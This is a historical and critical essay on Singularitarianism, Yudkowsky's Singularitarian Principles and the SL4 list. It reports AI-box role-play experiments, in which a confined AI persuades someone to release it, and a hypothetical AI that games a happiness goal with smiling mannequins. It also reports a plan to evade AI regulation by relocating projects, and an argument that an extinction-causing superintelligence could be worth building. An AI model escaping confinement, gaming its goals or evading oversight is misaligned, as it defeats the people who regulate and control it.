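# Singularitarianism and Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles" on the SL4 mailing list

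## Who were the Singularitarians, and what part did SL4 play?

Singularitarianism was a small movement of the late 1990s and early 2000s whose members wanted to help create an intelligence greater than any human's. Most of its doctrine came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a web page dated 1 January 2000, defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it is desirable to create such an intelligence through technology "and who works to that end".

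The idea of the Singularity came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who used the term on a panel in 1982 and in a magazine piece the next year. Vinge had tried to extrapolate technology and found he could not see past the arrival of minds cleverer than his own. He wrote that history then reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The comparison is with the centre of a black hole, where our models of physics fail.

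Other people soon used "Singularity" for other things, which annoyed Yudkowsky enough that he wrote to a programmers' magazine in March 2000. In the letter, which he later reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he described how futurists had begun drawing graphs that shoot up to infinity. In the best-known argument of this kind, computing speed doubles in two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and the endless series of doublings would fit inside four years. Yudkowsky admitted to having half-seriously entertained this. But for him "Singularity" meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of our predictions, neither of which requires infinities.

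His followers did not always keep to that. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide for newcomers, Gordon Worley called the Singularity the time "when technology progresses infinitely fast". He also reported that Singularitarians expected it between the time of writing and about 2030.

Nearly all of these people were already transhumanists, who believed that humans could and should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces that outlook to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment and to Condorcet, who wondered whether medicine might one day postpone death almost indefinitely. The Extropians were a libertarian and very optimistic wing of transhumanism, and in the 1990s their mailing list was the main place to discuss these ideas. In *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, Yudkowsky (2000) still called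 it the "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists" in November 2000. The Singularitarians came from that list and shared its members' love of gadgets and dislike of authority.

### How the word changed hands

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" but "didn't do much with it", Yudkowsky recalled in a comment under the blog post *Guardians of the Gene Pool*. When Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", and Plus agreed. This is Yudkowsky's account alone, given years later, though there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

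Yudkowsky's redefinition of the word is better documented. In the Principles he quoted an older definition, presumably Plus's, under which a Singularitarian is one who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. He changed "-arian" to mean an active advocate rather than a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself rather than the idea of it. Under his definition, someone who thought the Singularity unlikely but desirable and worked to raise the odds was a Singularitarian, while someone who expected it very soon but did nothing about it was not.

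The redefinition did not last. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, with a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He applied the word to anyone, activist or not, who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. He also defined the Singularity differently, as a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and expected it around 2045. Kurzweil had far more readers than Yudkowsky, and the word's meaning broadened further after him. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, some writers now apply the word to anyone who predicts a technological singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

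### The restricted list of 1999

The activist meaning was in use well before the Principles. On 5 April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, told the Extropians that he was opening a new mailing list for people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". It was to start on 11 April. (In the charter he gave the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", evidently a slip, since the Sunday was in April.)

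A couple of mailing lists about the Singularity already existed. In September 1998, one Extropian had just set up a list on the nature of superintelligence, and den Otter was recommending another on practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it (den Otter, 1998, *Singularity mailing list*). Yudkowsky wanted something narrower, a place where people would pool "time, brains, influence, and money" and get projects started. He had heard complaints that the Extropians list had too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts. He designed the new list to address all three.

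Yudkowsky vetted applicants to keep bad posts off the list. Each had to send him a proposed first post, a link showing why the list should be "begging you to join", or a short account of themselves. The account had to cover how long they had known about the Singularity, what they could contribute, and which known Singularitarians or Extropians would vouch for them. Once admitted, members could post without a moderator's approval, but Yudkowsky would remove anyone who could not spell, reason or stay on topic.

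Yudkowsky sought rich members to address the lack of resources. He said openly that the movement had plenty of brains but not much money, so he would set the entry standards by supply and demand. He would relax the requirement of dedication far enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested, while poor enthusiasts would face the strictest standards. Somebody evidently asked whether the list was only for rich people, because four days later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, answered that it was also for volunteers, students, writers and researchers. He did not want the merely curious to join, because their presence would make other members less willing to share proprietary ideas. He had in mind a weekly summary for them, with the names removed.

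To keep discussion practical, Yudkowsky's charter barred personal improvement, philosophy and ethics, any question that did not bear on an immediate choice, and "whether a future is desirable in principle". A member could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. Yudkowsky's topic list also limited debate. One member could answer an opinion piece and its author could reply, but after that the two had to return to the Extropians list or wait a week and write a proper counter-article. Members could also vote, and would need 80% support before anyone could say "Singularitarians think" something.

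The most revealing of these rules banned debate about whether it was a good idea to build something smarter than humanity as fast as possible, which would surely be an outsider's first question. Yudkowsky had a fair reason for the ban, since a working group that reopens its founding premise every week gets little done. He called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and told people where to take them. He also disclaimed any authority to decide who was a Singularitarian. Still, the effect was to gather the people most likely to act on the premise on a list where nobody could challenge it.

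It is hard to tell how well the list worked. Members had to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author marked it public, so most of what outsiders can learn about the traffic comes from remarks made elsewhere. The list was still active in September 2000, when members were arguing there about what to call the group.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

SL4 was Yudkowsky's other list. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four", from a scale he devised to measure how radical a future a person can contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, introduced the scale in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* by asking readers which level they could face with "calm acceptance". Someone at level two can calmly contemplate exploring the galaxy, and someone at level four can do the same with the Singularity. People soon began using the levels to describe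 what fascinated them, and Yudkowsky reminded them in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what no longer shocked them. The list was for people who were no longer shocked by the Singularity and wanted to discuss the details.

SL4 was running by March 2000. The earliest trace is a post of 12 March, preserved in a reply sent three weeks later, Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*. The post passed on a newspaper story about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A, who ran a software company, proposed that humanity might extend its control of the universe with the help of his company's products. Joy's question was whether the technological future was desirable, which would have been out of bounds on the restricted list.

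Yudkowsky and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build a beneficial superintelligence, and by 2 September he was signing his messages as its Research Fellow. Its central project became what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose designers make its goals benevolent and ensure that they stay so. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a first design. Much later the Institute sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate organisation, as *The Singularity Wars* recounts, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

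Within sixteen months, the Singularitarians had acquired a private list, a creed, a discussion list and an organisation. Yudkowsky controlled who joined the private list and then let them post freely. On SL4, which had a public archive and no comparable entrance exam, he controlled what people said. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, and one that favoured advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". The associated chat room was slightly more open to beginners, and SL4's web page described it as "sometimes newbie-friendly. (Sometimes.)"

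An example of SL4's moderation survives because Yudkowsky was proud of it. In April 2002, when political quarrels were taking over the Extropians list, he described in *Re: POLITICS + POSTHUMAN FUTURES* how "a certain mailing list that shall go unnamed" dealt with the problem, conceding at once that he was fooling nobody (Yudkowsky, 2002). The moderator, almost certainly Yudkowsky himself, had told subscribers that they might have a favourite political team, and that it might even be the best team for the Singularity, but that they should not cheer for it on the list.

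SL4 has no clear closing date. It still carried announcements in September 2008, when Fox (2008), in *[sl4] Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* invited subscribers to the Institute's conference. By then some regulars had moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, where people could comment without subscribing, and later to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of it. In March 2011 a long-time reader proposed formally closing the list, which was already defunct in practice. By that reader's count, LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. The few people who responded disagreed, and after that the list received little except spam.

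### SL4 and the Principles

The surviving record gives little evidence that the Principles came out of SL4 or that people fought over them there. Yudkowsky dated the Principles ten weeks before the first trace of SL4 and published them on his own website. The Singularitarian community at that point was the one on the restricted list. One stated purpose of the Principles, to make it easier to say "Singularitarians think", matches the purpose of that list's voting rule almost word for word.

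The messages that cite the Principles are on the Extropians list. In September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*, referred a reader to them after a joke about the group's name. In October, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, recommended them to an admirer of the Extropians' own statement of principles, looked them over again, and noticed that they needed revising, which he did the following April. Searches of the SL4 archive and its mirror turn up no message that cites or disputes the Principles. This is weak evidence that none exists, because search engines cover only a small part of either site, and a full reading of the archive might well turn up several.

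SL4 gave the movement a place to discuss its work. In April 2001 Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* pointed an Extropian to the list's archive for recent arguments about building an open-source "seed AI" (one that improves itself), how the public would react to the Singularity, and how the Institute should handle the press. Subscribers also reported there on their "AI-box" experiments, role-playing games in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

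The Institute also used the list to recruit and raise money. In May 2004 its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, posted a bulletin to SL4, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), seeking "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise" to join a development team with two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. He also sought $10,000 in matching funds towards what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The sums were very small for an organisation that proposed to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. The largest gift of the previous two months had been $7,000, and the regular donors gave between $10 and $150 a month.

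Emerson used "Singularitarian" in Yudkowsky's sense, for people who would come and do the work. The moderator used it the same way in 2002, telling SL4 that political argument was "not the rational distribution of effort for a Singularitarian". Yudkowsky had used nearly the same phrase in the Principles when discussing how believers in quite different Singularities should divide their efforts.

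## What do the Singularitarian Principles say?

Yudkowsky wrote the Principles in a compact edition and an extended one, which he described as a commentary on the first. The extended edition consists of a preface and nine principles. He labelled four of them "definitional":

1. Singularity: the way a Singularitarian pictures the Singularity shapes his or her character.
2. Activism: a Singularitarian works to make the Singularity happen.
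3. Ultratechnology: the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology and without magic.
4. Globalism: a Singularitarian wants a Singularity for the whole human race, never a private one.

The other five are "descriptive":

5. Apotheosis: the Singularity might give every human being endless growth.
6. Solidarity: the Singularity belongs to all of humanity and is its best chance of survival.
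7. Intelligence: greater minds would judge better than ours, even about right and wrong.
8. Independence: each Singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal and owes nobody obedience.
9. Nonsuppression: Singularitarians do not use coercion to stop other people's technologies.

*The Extropian Principles*, which More (1996) sent to the Extropians' mailing list, had already explained the attitudes Extropians share "to various degrees". Yudkowsky at first wanted his principles to be much stricter. In draft 0.1 he tried to make each one an absolute test that would work even on a Singularitarian AI, but he had to add so many hedges that most of them "ceased to be interesting". Only four worked as absolute tests, and he thought those four failed to convey the spirit of the movement. He therefore kept them as definitions and wrote the rest as descriptions of what most Singularitarians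 believed. People could renounce most of the principles and still count as Singularitarians, though someone who matched none of the nine was "almost certainly not a Singularitarian".

The division is less tidy than the labels suggest. The principle of Singularity mostly describes a psychological effect, and Activism comes with a sliding scale. Yudkowsky insisted on only two principles, Ultratechnology and Globalism, because he feared that someone would hijack the word. Independence is supposed to be a description, but he admitted that it was "a potential rather than an actuality" and perhaps more his own philosophy than anyone else's. Worley, who told newcomers that the Principles were "just his ideas", wrote that they outline the qualities almost all Singularitarians have, "or should, anyway".

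Although the group was small, Yudkowsky wanted a definition because he was thinking of the last few years before the Singularity, when every personal computer would hold an AI and programmers would openly discuss how to trigger it. Everyone who took the Singularity seriously would then be trying to influence it, and he wanted to be able to say which of them were its friends. He also hoped to hold the community together, give outsiders a simple summary and strengthen members' commitment. He wrote that he meant, to some extent, to "shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme" (the idea as it spreads from one person to the next), which partly explains why the definitions include so much about feelings.

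### Believing and acting

Singularitarians disagreed about what the Singularity would bring. Some expected little more than very fast economic growth that would end poverty. Others expected the planet to become one vast computer, with every human living as software in a private paradise. Yudkowsky thought these differences should have little effect on what anyone did, but that the "Singularity-dream", as opposed to the event, strongly affected the people who held it.

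The effect is supposed to begin when a person tries to imagine the most intelligent being possible and starts to imitate it. Nobody can match even the imagined being, but a person can copy it at moments, especially emotional and philosophical ones, when it would act more rationally than humans naturally do. With enough self-awareness and some cognitive science, the person can then identify more and more of their personality as merely human, and try to remove, counteract or use those parts. Yudkowsky hoped that Singularitarians would absorb some of the strangeness of their subject this way and use it "to shock people at parties".

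He gave no evidence for any of this, and he was probably generalising from himself. Because people base the superintelligence they imagine on their own ideas, someone with a mistaken idea of rationality will copy the mistake, with more confidence than before. Yudkowsky did say that the dream was "still a human concept, nothing like the Singularity-event itself", but he did not draw this conclusion.

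Under Activism, Yudkowsky put rough numbers on the shift from believing to acting. Someone who helps when a chance comes along scores 25 per cent, someone who looks for chances scores 50, and someone who makes full-scale plans and creates chances scores 80. Because talent and circumstances limit what people can do, he then adjusted the scale to measure the will and dedication that usually lead to such activities, rather than the activities themselves. He conceded that many Singularitarians were less active than they wanted to be, and that for the moment their activism might consist of "waiting for something to do".

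This makes the test much weaker, because a person who waits with the right attitude now passes. Yudkowsky had been just as lenient in April 1999, when someone asked whether his restricted list would accept lurkers (people who read but never post). He answered that the list had no lurkers or posters, "only Singularitarians", and that anyone trying to bring about the Singularity could join without posting.

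Singularitarians did not have much to do yet. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, tried to fix that on the date the Principles bear by announcing to the Extropians a much longer companion document, with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called for a new programming language, an open-source AI project, an industry built around it and a nonprofit institute to pay for the parts that volunteers could not do. Its statement of purpose ended by inviting readers who wanted to help to join the Singularitarian list.

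### A Singularity for everyone

Yudkowsky rejected scenarios in which the first group to develop the key technology takes control of the universe and everyone else scratches out a living or dies. He thought the forces involved would be so large that the differences between one human and another would not matter, and compared them to "a tidal wave washing across a pond". But his definition of a Singularitarian did not require agreement on this point. A Singularitarian could believe that the first group would win everything, as long as they were willing to let another Singularitarian get there first.

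Yudkowsky's argument for Globalism rests on an analogy with the word "libertarian". A libertarian advocates liberty for a whole society, whether out of selfishness, high-minded principle or an astrologer's advice. Someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian, since he might do well under a dictatorship if he were the dictator. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, a Singularitarian can be entirely selfish but has to advocate a Singularity that happens to the human race. He was careful not to criticise selfishness because several transhumanist philosophies were built on it, which he attributed to an overreaction against Communism.

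Globalism requires people to accept for themselves whatever fate they expect most of humanity to meet, but it does not require altruism. People who are in it "for the godhood" must believe that godhood is open to everyone, and people who think the Singularity will exterminate humanity must believe that it will exterminate them too. Yudkowsky treated this as a necessary condition because, without it, people who wanted a Singularity for a chosen few could take over the word. If that happened, he wrote, outsiders would be correct to call them Nazis.

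The analogy is imperfect, though, because libertarians think liberty is good and want everyone to have it, while Globalism requires only that the advocate share the outcome, however good or bad it is. It therefore excludes a person who would save only herself but admits a person who would save nobody. Yudkowsky was looser still in the *Plan*, where he defined the Singularitarians' goal as at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He thought most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity widely, so billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure". The *Plan* thus treats sharing the Singularity with humanity as something most members happen to want, while the Principles make it a condition of membership.

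### The hope and the reason

Yudkowsky wanted every Singularitarian to hope for apotheosis, which meant unlimited growth in intelligence and strength of personality for every human being. He rated this well above freedom from pain or "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures". He also took seriously the possibility that it could not happen. Superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for spare atoms. Perhaps, he added, the superintelligences would even be right, and humans clever enough to understand the question would agree and kill themselves.

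Yudkowsky's own motive was to end suffering. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and most of the rest lead unhappy lives. He could face the fact of child abuse, torture and poverty because he was working to stop all of it permanently. "It's not a promise," he wrote. "It can never be a promise." He could offer unhappy people only the knowledge that someone was working on it. He wrote that the work also freed him from the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in a rich country. That relief came from trying, so he would have it whether or not the Singularity ever arrived.

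Other Singularitarians were sometimes less cautious. In his guide for newcomers, Worley wrote that "we expect to see general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering", with people living for as long as they liked. But he also warned in the guide that the Singularity had a high chance of going wrong at the time.

Apotheosis was the hope, but Yudkowsky called Intelligence his "ultimate reason" for being a Singularitarian. He argued that a dog could not have understood an ape, a hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the 1800s. People today rely on arguments that those earlier minds had never encountered, so by today's standards those minds would have got the deepest questions wrong. Yudkowsky included his own past selves, saying that without what he had learned in the last five years he would "get everything wrong". He saw no reason to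 think this process had ended. He believed that at least as many fundamental arguments were still undiscovered, so the best thing to do was to create a mind that could find them.

Yudkowsky had a reply to anyone who disputed the authority of intelligence. Any argument the critic uses is one that nobody would have thought of at some earlier point in history, so by relying on it, the critic admits that later and better thinking overrules what came before.

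His examples mix two kinds of progress. Apes differ from dogs in their brains, but people in the 1800s had much the same brains as Socrates and simply knew more. Progress that comes from knowing more is as good a reason to be patient and keep studying as it is to build a superintelligence. And a mind that understands morality better than we do might still not care about it. Yudkowsky left little room for that possibility here, because he held that intelligence is "the essence of morality", a statement he called rather vague.

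He also wanted this principle to protect the movement from fanaticism. "I may be a fanatic," he wrote, but he would not be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour, never excuse bad thinking because it helped the cause, and let the objection "That's stupid" override any ideology, including an ideology of intelligence. This is a sensible rule, but it only works for people who can tell when something is stupid, which fanatics often can't. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the commitment was not enough without the ability to recognise intelligence, and left that ability as "a topic for some other page".

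### Who counts as a Singularitarian?

Yudkowsky's redefinition of "Singularitarian" had already ruled out people who expect the Singularity and do nothing about it, and Worley told newcomers the same. But under the Activism scale, someone who is willing to act can still qualify without doing anything.

Under Globalism, Yudkowsky excluded anyone who wants to be the first person to move their mind into a computer and expects to win everything and leave the rest of humanity "out in the cold". He called such a person a posthumanist, even if they would cause a Singularity by succeeding.

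Someone who expects the Singularity to kill everyone, herself included, can be a Singularitarian. This is the strangest consequence of the Principles, and Yudkowsky plainly intended it. To meet the basic definition, she must find the creation of a greater intelligence desirable even if everyone dies, presumably because she thinks that what comes afterwards will be better than humanity. Someone who is merely resigned to that outcome does not meet the definition.

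The last case is an AI that promotes the Singularity only as a temporary step towards some other goal. Yudkowsky counted it as a Singularitarian, which is consistent with his view that motives do not matter and that "shared ulterior motives" are all that unite Singularitarians. But it is hard to see what Globalism would mean for such an AI, because a machine may have no way to share humanity's fate. It would also stop supporting the Singularity as soon as another route to its goal seemed better.

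### From draft 0.1 to the revision of 2001

The surviving text is version 1.0.2, which Yudkowsky revised on 19 April 2001. The copyright notice starts in 1999, so draft 0.1 probably dates from that year, before the version of 1 January 2000. On 2 September 2000, Yudkowsky told a fellow Extropian to pay particular attention to the principle of Independence, so it was in the text by then.

On 11 October, Yudkowsky put a revision of his own Principles on his to-do list while replying to Elaine Walker. She liked an older version of the Extropian Principles because it was short, had "GRIT" and was easy to remember and chant.

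In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused work on a technical paper to write what he called a small subpaper, "Friendly AI". It took him eight months and ended up more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. He released it for comment on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) and revised the Principles the next day.

Three passages in the surviving text mention Friendly AI and are almost certainly additions from after September 2000. The one under Globalism changes Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity would affect all humans in exactly the same way because their differences were too small to matter. The added sentence allows that a Friendly AI might respect each person's choices, in which case it would respect everyone's. People could then have quite different fates, depending on what they chose.

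Under Apotheosis, he wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent being would also be "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness or love to a human. "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated," he wrote. In the third addition, a single sentence under Intelligence, he explained that his Friendly AI work aimed to give an AI at least human ability in philosophy, so that nobody would have to choose one brand of altruism in advance.

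The references to the Singularity Institute could date from January 2000, even though the Institute did not exist until July, because the *Plan* had proposed an institute of that name in January. Under Activism, Yudkowsky wrote that things might pick up soon "with the creation of the Singularity Institute", which sounds more like January 2000 than April 2001, when the Institute was nine months old.

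The mirror of this version has markers for twenty notes, but the notes themselves are missing, along with any qualifications Yudkowsky made in them. He last modified the *Plan* six days after the Principles, and by then he was warning readers that much of it was obsolete. The revised Principles had no such warning, though he later kept them in a directory of his website named "obsolete".

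## Why did they want the Singularity quickly, and why did Yudkowsky change course?

The restricted list's stated aim in 1999 was to reach the Singularity quickly. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for wanting this in the Principles, mostly under "Solidarity" and "Nonsuppression".

### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky first argued that human-level minds can't last forever. If humanity survives another thousand years, someone will build an AI or start re-engineering brains, whatever safeguards exist. In a million years even evolution would produce a superintelligence, and in a few hundred billion the universe will become unliveable. Leaving the problem to a later generation would therefore not change that generation's options. He also cited the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. He thought that if a species could survive indefinitely at its natural level of intelligence,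 some older one would have filled the universe by now. But he conceded that he could not think of any fate for intelligent species that would explain why we see none of them, so the paradox gives his argument little support.

Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity quickly because he feared that a superweapon would come first. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because intelligence "can have conscience", and "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". His argument depends on the second claim, which is close to a guarantee, but the mere possibility of a conscience doesn't establish it.

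The superweapon he had in mind was nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that if work continued at its current rate, nanotechnology had even odds of arriving by 2010, AI would arrive in 2020, and uploading (moving a human mind into a computer) would arrive in 2040. He thought AI was easy to speed up, even though it was about ten years behind nanotechnology, but that uploading had no hope of catching up. He therefore set a target date of 2010, with 2005 "being preferable". He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he didn't think "we can afford to be picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity.

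Yudkowsky was much less sure how the war would start. He admitted he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos and could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. He still planned for losing the race, with survival stations in space and an AI design that could run by brute force on the first nanotechnological computers.

Although Yudkowsky believed nanotechnology would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", he opposed banning it. If the Western democracies did so, he argued, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He supported stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, as with nuclear weapons, but thought it suicidal not to develop them. He also wanted a truce among futurists. He reasoned that for everyone who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably someone who felt the reverse, and if they sabotaged each other,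 people with less foresight would end up in charge. He also thought that fear would spread, and that a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would soon become a law against AI as well.

His last reason was ethical. He thought people were too fallible to steer the future by force, and that he could not presume to know better than those developing the technologies he feared. This is a decent argument for humility, but it also counts against his own project. Someone who can't be trusted to decide which technologies to stop can hardly be trusted to decide that it is safe to build a mind that will determine everyone's future.

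Nonsuppression also allowed Singularitarians to resist suppression by others. Yudkowsky thought some researchers would escape a ban on AI, and he planned to be one of them. In the Plan, he wanted Singularitarians to fight any regulation of AI and to "evade those regulations if they are successful", if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

Delay also meant that many people then living would die of old age before the Singularity. "All four of my grandparents are alive," Yudkowsky wrote, and he wanted them to stay that way.

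Yudkowsky even thought a fatal Singularity might be worth choosing. He wrote that a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, Singularitarians included. He argued that people were going to die anyway, of old age or in a nanotechnological war, and that dying to create something better was "significantly less pointless". He thought this might be the best outcome available, though he didn't claim it was a good one. But the comparison leaves out all the later generations who would have lived if nobody had built a superintelligence, and it assumes that our replacement would be better than we are.

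### What a year of delay costs

In the Plan, Yudkowsky described a way to choose between actions. For each action, you multiply the estimated likelihood of each possible future by how good that future would be, then add up the results. You take the action with the highest total. He said he had never used the arithmetic, because getting the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten was enough.

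Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the roughly 6 billion people alive in 2000. His figure can help us judge whether to delay the Singularity, though the calculation here is not his. It assumes that a successful Singularity would end death at once, that a failed one would kill everybody, and that only people already alive count. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points.

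Even that threshold is too high, because it applies only if the Singularity would certainly have succeeded without the delay. If the chance of success was only one in two, the expected loss from the delay is halved, since a failed Singularity would have killed those people anyway. The threshold then drops to just under half a point. The expected loss from waiting therefore shrinks as the Singularity becomes more dangerous.

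Counting future people changes the answer. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom found that each year of delay in settling space would be a huge loss, but that losing the whole future would be so much worse that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed for a utilitarian who counts future people equally.

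The daily death toll Yudkowsky cited is the most moving part of his case for hurrying, but it isn't enough by itself, because even on the narrowest count of the lives at stake, a small gain in safety outweighs a year of deaths. His case depends on the claim that waiting would make extinction more likely, which his critics disputed.

### "Just hold the horses"

Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, lost patience in April 2001. He expected AIs to be powerful, grow fast and pursue their own agendas, and asked whether their supporters habitually let their children "play russian roulette". He thought a more than negligible chance of disaster was enough reason for everyone to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

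Yudkowsky replied that people could only minimise such risks, not eliminate them, and that those who could not emotionally tolerate risk made worse choices. He compared a fixed 20 per cent risk of extinction with a gamble that had a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent. The gamble's overall risk is 59.4 per cent. He thought people like Bill Joy would take it anyway because they could not accept any necessary risk, and that rogue groups would probably then develop the technology in secret.

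The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky made up the numbers, and his conclusion depends on them. With the same 20 and 60 per cent, gambling on restraint becomes the better choice once its chance of working rises above two in three. He was also answering a proposal to give up the technology, while Leitl had asked only for a pause. Yudkowsky thought it was too much to ask him to slow down unless Leitl could explain in detail why that would reduce the risk.

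A month later, Samantha Atkins made a related complaint on the same list. She wrote that the fast path "assumes a lot of 'friggin magic'", because people would have to build a superintelligence and also make it wise and Friendly, and that a miscalculation would be "completely catastrophic". She preferred to augment human minds gradually, which might preserve compassion and would not let a few people impose the change on everyone else. Yudkowsky called the slow scenario silly because it required an AI to reach human level and then stay there for fifty years. He also said he didn't see the connection to Friendliness.

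Atkins answered that she did not believe anyone could build an AI that "flashes to superintelligence" and also make it Friendly and wise in the time he had in mind. Her argument was stronger. Yudkowsky had a good reason to expect a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes, which is a reason to be more careful beforehand.

Yudkowsky's answer to Ben Goertzel was better. Goertzel ran the technical side of Webmind, an AI company, and pictured an AI that gradually became more intelligent while working within the human economy. They discussed this on SL4, and in October 2000 Yudkowsky said he hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him to "overdesign" for a rapid takeoff. Overdesigning is ordinary engineering caution, and it makes sense whichever of them was right about the speed of takeoff. By May 2003 Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he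 said "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

### Who should decide?

That month, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Singularity Institute had ignored the political process. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments. The owners would give the AIs their own values, which were profit for corporations and military power for governments. He believed only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

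Yudkowsky answered on SL4 that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who understood minds well enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that were fair to the whole species. Because anyone without that understanding would destroy the world by accident, people quarrelling over the AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also rejected six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that a government official could look at a design and tell whether it was safe.

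He then challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, which he said no supporter of regulation had yet managed to do. Hibbard drafted one. It required any learning machine that could perform more than about 10^15 operations a second to start with human happiness as the only thing it was trained to seek. The machine would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. To enforce this, Hibbard suggested chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, limits on sales of the most powerful chips, inspectors inside design teams, and treaties like those on weapons.

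Three days earlier, Hibbard had written that real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulation would be counter-productive until somebody made a breakthrough. He also argued that outlaws were unlikely to win the race, because they would have to hide their computers and staff while the government could put huge resources into its own safe project.

Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could satisfy Hibbard's rule by filling the world with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", all with happy faces. The AI would seem to work properly until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. This is a strong objection to Hibbard's choice of goal, but it doesn't apply to the chip controls, inspectors and treaties.

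The exchange then grew angrier. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard accused the Institute's side of "contempt for the democratic process" and said they reminded him of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. As further evidence, he cited Atkins, who had told SL4 that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Two years before making that remark, Atkins had warned that most of the human race might not be happy with Yudkowsky's arrangement.

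The charge about tone is fair. Yudkowsky was right that a majority vote can't make a faulty design work, but this doesn't settle who may risk everyone's lives. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) later asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce a friendly design without government.

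### How the hurry ended

Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come quickly even before he had most of these arguments for it. In December 1996, in a thread about whether people were worshipping the Singularity, he told the Extropians that "we should make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else". At that point he wanted to enhance human intelligence first, because he doubted that an unenhanced person could design an AI. He thought the question of whether the resulting superintelligences would be ethical could wait until after the Singularity, and that "of course" was the only answer anyone needed until then.

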